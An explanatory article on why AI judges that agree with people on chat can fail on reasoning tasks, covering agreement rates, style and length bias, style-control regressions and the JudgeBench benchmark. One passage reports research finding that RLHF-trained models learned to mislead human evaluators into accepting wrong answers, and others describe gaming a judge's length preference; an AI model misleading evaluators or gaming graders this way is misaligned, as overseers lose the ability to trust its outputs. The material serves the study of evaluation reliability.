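# Why AI judges that do well on chat can fail on reasoning tasks

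## What an AI judge does and what its agreement with people shows

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of other AI models. Most judges are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human grading is slow and costly, especially when only an expert can tell a good answer from a bad one. Judges became known for doing well on chat. Given two chatbot answers to an everyday request, a strong judge mostly picks the one that people pick. Developers have since used judges for mathematics, code and hard factual questions. Many of the same judges miss errors on these tasks, or prefer a wrong answer to a right one because it is better presented.

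An AI judge reads a question, one or two answers to it, and grading instructions, then returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the two basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in their version. In pairwise comparison, it reads a response pair (two answers to the same question) and picks the better one or declares a tie. In both formats, they instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to write a short explanation before the verdict.

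The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added, since 6 models make 15 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments, but the scores can miss a small difference between two answers and may shift when someone swaps the judge for a newer model. Pairwise comparison also suffers from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of very similar answers and then reversed the order. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, kept its verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, kept it in 23.8% and otherwise nearly always chose whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both runs agree.

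### Kinds of judge and what they are for

The simplest kind of AI judge is the prompted judge, a general language model that gets grading instructions but no extra training for the job. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompted judges from fine-tuned and multi-agent judges. Developers train fine-tuned judges further on human preferences or on a stronger model's verdicts. In a multi-agent judge, several models debate or pool their opinions, which takes more computation.

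Reward models are closely related to AI judges. Developers train them on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better answer, and the model returns only a score for each answer. In the usual method, if answers A and B get the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded preferences. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a reward model learns to favor correct answers only to the extent that the recorded preferences do. A generative reward model writes an analysis before its verdict, much like a prompted judge. Tan and colleagues describe the two fields as gradually converging.

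The most visible use of judges is to rank models. A developer runs many models on the same questions and orders them by score or by share of comparisons won. Judges also pick the best of several answers. For example, a developer might sample sixteen answers to one question and keep only the top-scoring one. In training, the judge's scores serve as the reward, and the developer adjusts a model (the policy model) to produce more of what scores well. A bad judge does the most harm in training because the policy model learns whatever the judge wrongly rewards, whereas a bad ranking misleads only the people who read it.

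All of these can be reference-based, where the judge also gets a correct answer to compare against, or reference-free, where it doesn't. Chat judging is mostly reference-free because a request like "write a travel post about Hawaii" has no correct answer.

### The agreement rate

Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions split evenly among writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and humanities. Each question has a follow-up, such as writing a travel post and then rewriting it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast around 3,000 votes, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time,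 compared with 81% agreement between two human voters. In a second test, on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors question two anonymous chatbots and vote for one, GPT-4 agreed with the human voter 87% of the time.

These figures leave out ties. The 85% comes from the 859 of 1,343 votes in which both the person and GPT-4 named a winner. When ties are included, and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers are counted as ties, agreement drops to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them.

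GPT-4's agreement with people (85%) could exceed people's agreement with each other (81%) even if GPT-4 judged no better than a person. Suppose three voters choose A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues point this out themselves.

GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on how evenly matched the models were. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, so some of the comparisons were lopsided. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and near 100% for the most unequal pairs. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone using a judge to tell two good models apart.

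The agreement rate combines all eight categories, and 30 of the 80 questions are on mathematics, reasoning or coding. The voters could consult a reference solution for some of the mathematics and reasoning questions, so they did not always judge unaided.

### The test on mathematics

By contrast, in a small experiment in the same paper, GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions. Zheng and colleagues had it judge two weak models' answers to ten questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. With the ordinary instructions, it failed 14 times out of 20. It failed 6 times when the instructions told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and 3 times when it first solved the problem without seeing the two answers and the researchers then gave it that solution as a reference.

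The reference answers in the third version were GPT-4's own, so they added no outside knowledge. On most of these questions, then, the judge could find the right answer by itself but failed to after reading wrong ones. One question asks for the total price of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, which is \$280. One model answered \$115 and the other \$295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals of \$100, \$90 and \$90, but added them up to \$295 and declared the second model right. When asked the question on its own, it answered \$280. The test used only ten questions and one judge, which has long since been superseded, so it can't establish how common this failure is. But it did show in 2023 that a judge could match people's judgments on chat and still fail at grading sums it was able to do.

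Giving a judge a reference solution can also cause errors. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared five AI judges with a human marker on GPT-3.5's answers to physics questions. Supplying the solution removed 85% of the cases in which judges gave credit that the human marker withheld. It also made judges reject more answers that the human accepted, typically because a sound answer did not have the expected form. When the researchers gave the judges a slightly altered, false solution, all five judges gave zero on five questions to an answer that had earned full marks from the human. A judge with a reference is largely checking whether the answer matches it, which works as long as the reference is right and correct answers look alike.

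### Substance, style and which comes first

Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to the question "A train covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes. What is its average speed?" The first answer is just "80 km/h", which is correct. The second has a heading, numbered steps, a result in bold and a closing offer of further help, but it gives 83.7 km/h because it converts the time to 2.15 hours instead of 2.25. An answer's substance is whether it is factually and logically correct. Its style covers the features that can change while correctness stays the same: length, formatting, tone and fluency. Adding the same heading and steps to "80 km/h" would change its style but not its substance. A judge has a style bias if it tends to favour one style when substance is equal, or even when the other answer is more correct.

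Style has some value. Numbered steps, for example, help a reader and may well accompany more careful work. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government. It notes that an earlier attempt to correct arena rankings for length and formatting could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

A judge therefore needs an order of priorities, and Tan and colleagues propose one. An answer should first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and only then suit the reader's taste. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but it should rank below "Barcelona", which is false but at least attempts the question. "Barcelona" should in turn rank below "Madrid", even if the wrong answer is better presented, because taste should decide only between answers that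 are both correct.

The MT-Bench instructions don't rank their criteria, so accuracy is one of six and has no more weight than creativity. Some newer instructions do rank them. One of the prompts in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an experiment with the judge of Arena-Hard, a popular automatic benchmark, makes correctness primary and tells the judge to rate a more helpful but less correct answer lower. This makes the priority clear, but it doesn't help a judge that can't find the error.

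### From chat to reasoning

Anyone who trusts a judge on reasoning because it did well on chat is relying on an argument like this:

1. On chat answers, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.
2. People's preferences track the quality of answers.
3. What makes a chat answer good also makes an answer to a reasoning question good.
4. So the judge can be trusted to grade reasoning.

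Few people would accept all four claims. Zheng and colleagues noted that AI judges grade mathematics poorly, and recommended using preference benchmarks alongside ordinary tests of ability. But a team that chooses its judge by an agreement rate on chat and then uses it on proofs is relying on all four. The first has decent support, with the qualifications above. The second is easy to leave unexamined because the human votes are the standard the judge is measured against. Tan and colleagues object that such work assumes annotators judge objectively and make no mistakes, an assumption that may be fair for simple questions but fails as the questions get harder.

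In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on mathematics questions with a definite answer. Two recent AI models marked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 comparisons on which both models agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% were votes for the wrong answer and possibly some ties. Voters' mistakes came mostly on complex formulas or on calculations that require precision, such as taxes and discount rates. When both answers were right, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases. They also picked one in 79% of cases when the prompt was just a greeting like "hi there", which suggests that a fair number of votes are close to arbitrary.

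So preference tracks correctness here, but only loosely, which means that agreement rates can favor a less accurate judge. On the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, a judge that always picked the right one would agree with the voters 74% of the time, while a judge that copied every one of the voters' choices, including the mistakes, would agree 100% of the time.

Votes seem to be more reliable when voters can check the answers and do so. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where people compare programs they can run, had two experienced programmers re-judge 470 of the conversations after executing all the code. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). When answers include citations, some groups of voters seem to check them more than others. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on chatbots that search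 the web, citations that supported the claim next to them raised an answer's appeal (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature, found that its users do prefer citations that are relevant and attached to the right claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

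The best-known study of people facing persuasive wrong answers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), should be interpreted with care. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was right. They could see the text and a model's argument for one of the answers. Programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for right decisions. The study compared model answers from before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on scores from a reward model or some other stand-in for human approval. Before RLHF, people accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about texts, depending on the version of the experiment, and 30% of the wrong programs. After RLHF, they accepted 65% to 70%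 of the wrong answers about texts and 48% of the wrong programs, although the models had barely become more accurate.

The study's headline is that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that. They found that the training code had cut the texts so short that in 86–88% of the examples the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model never saw the text at all. A model in that position can only learn to sound right. In the one setting that they reran, with the full text restored and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the drift towards empty persuasion disappeared. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluation has the same limits. The critics have the better of this, I̶n̶

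 at least where the effects of training are concerned. But they did not repeat the human study, and its starting figures do not depend on what RLHF did. Careful, paid readers with the text in front of them accepted more than two in five wrong answers from a model that nobody had yet trained to win approval.

A newer experiment suggests why such mistakes persist. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, hard enough that people did no better than chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Those who didn't followed the always-right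 adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers conclude that a record of being right made no difference without feedback. A correct adviser had an advantage over an incorrect one only when participants had been very confident beforehand.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for preference data, because arguing with a determined persuader is harder than reading two answers side by side, where one answer can expose the error in the other. But feedback is missing from preference data too. Visitors to a chatbot arena vote and leave, and no one tells them later if, for example, a tax calculation was wrong.

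## How much weight judges give to style

People who vote in a chatbot arena sometimes choose the better presented answer when they can't check the content, and an AI judge that agrees with their votes may do the same. Its ordinary verdicts can't show whether it does, because stronger models tend to write answers that are both more accurate and better laid out. Researchers therefore test judges on altered answers. Some experiments keep the content fixed and change the presentation, so any preference must come from style. Others insert an error and leave the presentation alone, to measure how heavily the judge penalizes mistakes in content.

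### Five criteria and one verdict

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a fixed baseline model. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it compared each pair of answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They told the judge not to favour longer answers or let its judgement on one criterion affect another, but did not tell it how much each criterion should count. Most of the models tested were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that various developers had trained as assistants.

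The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

| Criterion | What the judge should look for | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Varied wording, creativity, a friendly tone, no formulaic lists or introductions | 0.999 |
| Completeness | Everything the intended reader needs in order to understand | 0.963 |
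| Correctness | True statements, no misleading generalizations, all instructions followed | 0.881 |
| Safety | No help with breaking the law or causing harm | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail | 0.114 |

A model's style score predicted its overall score almost perfectly, and better than its correctness score did. One 8B model even ranked above GPT-4, which Feuer and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's verbose, didactic and blandly polite replies.

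They then made several versions of the best-scoring model's answers, each with one kind of change applied to every answer, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For one version, they changed an important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the text and was told to keep its meaning. The model lost 13% of its original score for the factual errors, 8% for repetitive wording, 63% for compression, and 96% for a rude, sarcastic tone.

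These percentages don't measure how much the judge values facts relative to tone, because the alterations differ so much in size. In one published example, a user asks for a chatbot that can answer questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The false version of the long reply changes only one bullet point, to recommend formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version insults the user in nearly every line. Many readers would mind the sarcasm more than one bad tip among twenty. The sarcasm also broke an explicit rule, since the judge's instructions asked for a friendly tone. The compressed answers lost tips and code comments that a user might want.

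Still, 13% is a small penalty for an important error in every answer. The judge may have detected most of the errors and given them little weight, or it may have failed to detect most of them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. The judge didn't reward everything that looks scholarly. When the team padded answers with references, the score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

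### Rankings by judge and rankings by answer key

If judges give too much weight to style, a ranking based on their verdicts should differ from one based on known answers. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM, which mostly check answers against a key, agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94). Arena-Hard agreed fairly well with the human votes of Chatbot Arena (0.81), but only weakly with LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40). The human votes agreed better than Arena-Hard did with both LiveBench (0.65) and HELM (0.68).

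Eight models are too few for much confidence in these figures. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 with eight data points runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the apparent gap between the judge and the voters could be chance. The benchmarks also use different questions, and a model may be better at some than at others.

Comparing the same models before and after training is more informative. For this the team built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks covering world knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has 152,380 test items, all with known answers. The team then trained three models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models' scores on Arena-Hard, which are assigned by an AI judge, rose from 4.3 to 12.4, from 9.2 to 13.8 and from 18.0 to 40.8. But their world knowledge scores, which include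 mathematics, coding and reasoning, all fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Safety improved a little in two models and by 5 points in the third, and instruction following changed by at most 2 points in either direction.

### Whether style causes the verdict

The correlation of 0.999 is the study's weakest evidence that style influences verdicts. A judge could decide on correctness alone and then fill in the other ratings to match. Its style ratings would then correlate perfectly with its verdicts, even though style had no influence on them. Psychologists call the same tendency in people the halo effect.

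Something like this probably happened. In an appendix, Feuer and colleagues applied factor analysis, which looks for common components behind several ratings, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily, and about equally, on a single component, so the judge rated the three much as if they were one quality. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) later found the same with four judges, two of them reasoning models, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria.

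The follow-up also shows that combining verdicts can produce a near-perfect fit. The five ratings together explained about three quarters of the variation in GPT-4o mini's individual verdicts, but only 29% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's, even when it reasoned first. Once the researchers converted the verdicts into one score per model, as Arena-Hard does, the ratings explained nearly all of the variation. This is because combining hundreds of verdicts removes most of what is particular to each answer. The 2024 correlations also compare whole models, so they are weak evidence of what decided any one comparison.

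The altered answers are therefore the better evidence from 2024. They show that changes in style can shift a judge's verdict a great deal, but only for one model's answers and one small judge.

### Identical content, different formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a cleaner test with newer judges. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the notation that chat interfaces turn into headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders and could declare a tie, which was always the right verdict. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. A judge that never declares a tie and picks markdown 88% of the time scores +0.76. Soumik also tested length, using answers that a model had expanded to nearly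 three times their original size without adding new facts.

| Judge | Markdown, all questions | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

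Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Three of them chose it almost every time on mathematics, although each single-topic figure rests on only 20 comparisons. Preferences on length varied more, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. When Soumik cut thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges picked the complete version over the shortened one at least 88% of the time.

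Position bias was at most 0.04, far lower than in the 2023 MT-Bench study. But Soumik measured it by showing the judge the same answer twice, which is easy to recognize as a tie. He also ran comparisons of 400 real response pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. The order of the answers therefore still changes a fair number of verdicts, even if it no longer consistently favors the first answer.

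Two human annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The human result is weak evidence of what people prefer, because one annotator was Soumik himself and the two agreed on barely more than half of the pairs. Still, the gap between the annotators and the two Gemini models is too wide for the small sample to explain.

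All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. A more basic limit is that a judge with a bias of +1.00 between equal answers might still pick the correct answer whenever the two differ in substance, and use formatting only to break ties. To learn whether style can outweigh substance, researchers have to test pairs in which the worse answer has the style the judge prefers.

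### Style against substance

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from errors of judgment, which many earlier studies blur together. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" because it overlooks the mistake has made an error of judgment. It has a bias only if irrelevant features of the answer, or of how researchers present it, systematically change its verdict. To measure bias alone, the researchers took pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. A model rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as rich formatting from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that the better answer was still better. The researchers then counted how many of the judge's initially correct verdicts became wrong.

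Altering the formatting flipped 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, compared with 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Altering the length flipped 66%, 11%, 23% and 31%, respectively. Among seven reward models, formatting flipped between 20% and 50% of correct verdicts. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs poorly predicted how often verdicts flipped. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time on those pairs, yet one changed its correct verdicts twice as often as the other.

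The flip rate makes strong judges look worse than they are, because it ignores wrong verdicts that become right. Across all twelve features in the study, including position and claims about what the majority thinks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 69% to 48%, which is worse than guessing. However, the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro probably makes strong judges look better than they are, since it discarded any pair on which the new style had also changed Gemini's verdict.

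Scientific ideas are a harder case, because no answer key exists and a confident description can easily pass for a good plan. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, extracted 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers and had a model write each in 15 variants. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding grand visions or overconfident claims. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, inserting a logical flaw or adding real content. A third group combined the two, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence. The benchmark, SciStyleBench, has three measures:

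- The style bias index is the average difference in score between a restyled idea and a neutral paraphrase of it.
- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the idea with better substance gets the higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain words outscores a weak one in persuasive packaging.

Four general-purpose models, used as judges with and without related literature, averaged 0.566 on style bias, 50% on substance recognition and 55% on adversarial wins. Tied scores count as failures on the last two measures, so a judge that gave every idea the same mark would score 0%, and scores near 50% don't imply random guessing. The models also differed widely. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B preferred a plainly presented good idea to a weak one in polished packaging in 94% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75%, and Llama-3.1-8B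 in 1%. Leaving out Llama, an old and small model, raises the average adversarial win rate from 55% to 70%.

Low sensitivity to style can also be a bad sign. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it read literature from a fixed pool, but it gave nearly everything the same score and never scored the better idea above the worse one. Some of the measured style bias is also reasonable, since style affected clarity ratings most and a padded description may well be less clear. Human checkers found that about 90% of the style-only rewrites kept the same scientific quality, compared with about 83% of those with the most hype.

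Telling the judges to allow for style raised the adversarial win rate only from 55% to 57%. Ji and colleagues did better by training a small extra model to identify each idea's style and warn the judge about it. That raised adversarial wins to 90% and substance recognition to 76%, while the style bias index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501. Sensitivity to style and the ability to separate good ideas from bad ones can evidently change independently, since the judges improved greatly at the second while their scores still moved with style almost as much as before.

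### When style is part of quality

A chatbot developer could argue that much of this weight on style is justified. A friendly, well-organized answer is more useful than a rude or disorganized one, and a benchmark that tries to predict which chatbot people will like should count style. This argument holds for requests with no correct answer, such as a travel post, and for choosing between two answers of equal substance. It may also explain part of the result on mathematics. Soumik suggests that headings, lists and code blocks help readers more in technical answers than in stories.

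The defence depends on judges liking a style about as much as readers do. AlpacaEval, an automatic chat benchmark, shows how scores can mislead when they don't. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the benchmark reports how often the model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the designers at first made no correction for length because human annotators also liked longer answers. Then developers began to compete on the public ranking, and length turned out to be easy to exploit. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Few users would think the model was almost three times as good with the first request as with the second, since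 its knowledge was the same.

Nor does the defence cover questions with a definite answer, where correctness comes before presentation.

### Correcting a ranking for style

A benchmark can correct its ranking for style without changing the judge, by means of a regression on the recorded verdicts. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method for human votes, and it works the same way for an AI judge's verdicts. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$, chosen so that the difference between two models' strengths predicts how often one beats the other. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

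$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1-P(A \text{ beats } B)} = \beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_K z_K$$

The left side is the log-odds that A wins, which is zero when both are equally likely to win. Each $z$ measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and the matching $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters reward that feature. Li and colleagues used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) gives a $z$ of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates all the strengths and style weights together, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

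Suppose models A and B are equally strong, A always writes twice as much as B, and the weight on length is 1.2. Then $z$ is 1/3, the log-odds are 0.4, and A wins about 60% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would put A ahead, but one corrected for length ranks them equally.

When Li and colleagues applied this to Chatbot Arena in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than the other three features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds.

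Dubois and colleagues built a similar correction for AlpacaEval's judge:

$$\log\frac{P(m \text{ beats } b)}{1-P(m \text{ beats } b)} = \theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\sigma}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the baseline, $L$ the length of an answer and $\sigma$ the typical spread of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, each additional paragraph counts for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted chance of winning over all instructions gives the corrected win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

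The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant. That Arena ranking did not control for style. If removing the judge's preference for length brings its ranking closer to human voters' ranking, the judge had probably been giving length more weight than the voters did.

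Both corrections rest on assumptions that can fail. Li and colleagues point out that length may correlate with real quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning question includes its working. The regression would then treat some of that quality as style and remove it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, a 2024 paper on preference training, adds that AlpacaEval doesn't check that every model gives both long and short answers, which the method needs to estimate the effect of length. Developers can also exploit the length correction. When Dubois and colleagues cut all but a model's best answers down to a few characters, the correction raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. An added safeguard reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

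Style control corrects averages over many verdicts. It doesn't change individual verdicts, so it doesn't help a developer who uses the judge to pick the best of sixteen answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest trying to subtract a style term from individual scores during training, which would reduce the reward for padding. Using a reward model that is less biased towards length may also help. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that more often chose a concise good answer over a wordy bad one were associated with policy models less biased towards length.

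But neither formula has a term for correctness. Suppose two models write in exactly the same style, and one of them makes an arithmetic mistake in a third of its answers. If the judge misses the mistakes, it will favour each model about equally often. Every style difference is zero, so the regression has nothing to correct and rates the models as equally good. Similarly, if the two answers about the train's average speed had no headings or numbered steps, the judge would still have to work out whether 80 km/h or 83.7 km/h is right.

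## Telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions

A judge with no style bias can still pick the wrong answer because it doesn't notice the mistake. Detecting errors is a separate ability from resisting style, and it needs a different test. The two answers in each pair should look alike, so that style doesn't affect the judge's choice, and one must be definitely right and the other definitely wrong. JudgeBench, a benchmark Tan and colleagues published in 2024, comes close to this. It has 350 response pairs on hard questions, and GPT-4o got little more than half of them right when the benchmark came out.

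### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues started from existing test sets with answer keys. They took college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each, from MMLU-Pro. They took logic puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A program can mark responses using an answer key, so the labels don't depend on anyone's preferences.

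GPT-4o then answered each question several times, and the team kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. For the exam questions, they drew 100 from each subject, 1,400 in all, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 questions. From these, the team took 11 pairs per subject, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

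JudgeBench uses questions that a model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, because such a model was expected to also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper later tests this by having the judges solve the questions themselves. Pairing answers from different models would have been simpler, but a weak model's mistakes may be too obvious, each model has its own style, and judges often favour answers from their own model.

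The automatic marking program could reject a correct answer because of a typo. GPT-4o had to end each exam answer by repeating its chosen letter five times. On a question about which muscle moves the jaw to the right, it correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked the answer wrong. A pair containing that answer would have tested whether a judge notices a typo. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers too, and dropped any on which it and the program disagreed. The two agreed on 97.7% of the 7,000 exam answers.

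The finished benchmark has 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

### One pair worked through

One question concerns a communication channel that adds random noise to a signal. It asks for the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits that each use of the channel can carry reliably. The lecture notes of Xie, who taught information theory at Duke University, give the formula

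$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ is the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. In the JudgeBench question, the noise has a power of 1, and the output (signal and noise together) has a power of at most 2. Because the signal and the noise are independent, their powers add up, so the signal can have a power of at most 2 − 1 = 1. The capacity is therefore ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits.

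GPT-4o's right answer includes the subtraction, but its wrong answer treats the output limit of 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2) = 0.7925 bits.

Both answers state a formula, define its terms, substitute the numbers and give a result. The arithmetic in the wrong answer is correct, so a judge that only checks the calculation will find no error. To reject the answer, the judge has to account for the limit the question places on the output and what that limit implies for the signal.

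### What a guesser would score

Each judge compares every pair in both orders, the standard remedy for position bias. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a slightly stricter measure, called consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both orders.

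Under this rule, judges that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can get very different scores. A judge that guesses once per pair and sticks to its guess scores about 50%. One that guesses at random each time is right both times on about a quarter of the pairs, so it scores about 25%. One that always picks the first answer contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0%. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a judge prefers wrong answers.

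More generally, let $S$ be the share of single verdicts that are right, averaged over both orders, and $I$ the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts itself. If the judge never declares a tie, then

$$\text{score}=S-\frac{I}{2}$$

because a contradictory pair adds one right verdict out of two to $S$ but nothing to the score. For example, a judge that is right 65% of the time but contradicts itself on 30% of pairs scores 50%. Reward models escape this penalty, since they score each answer separately and the order makes no difference. A reward model that guessed would score about 50%.

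### The 2024 results

The table shows the percentage scores of some of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested. None of them was specially trained to reason at length. Models with such training did considerably better, even in the same study.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
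| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fuller prompt | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
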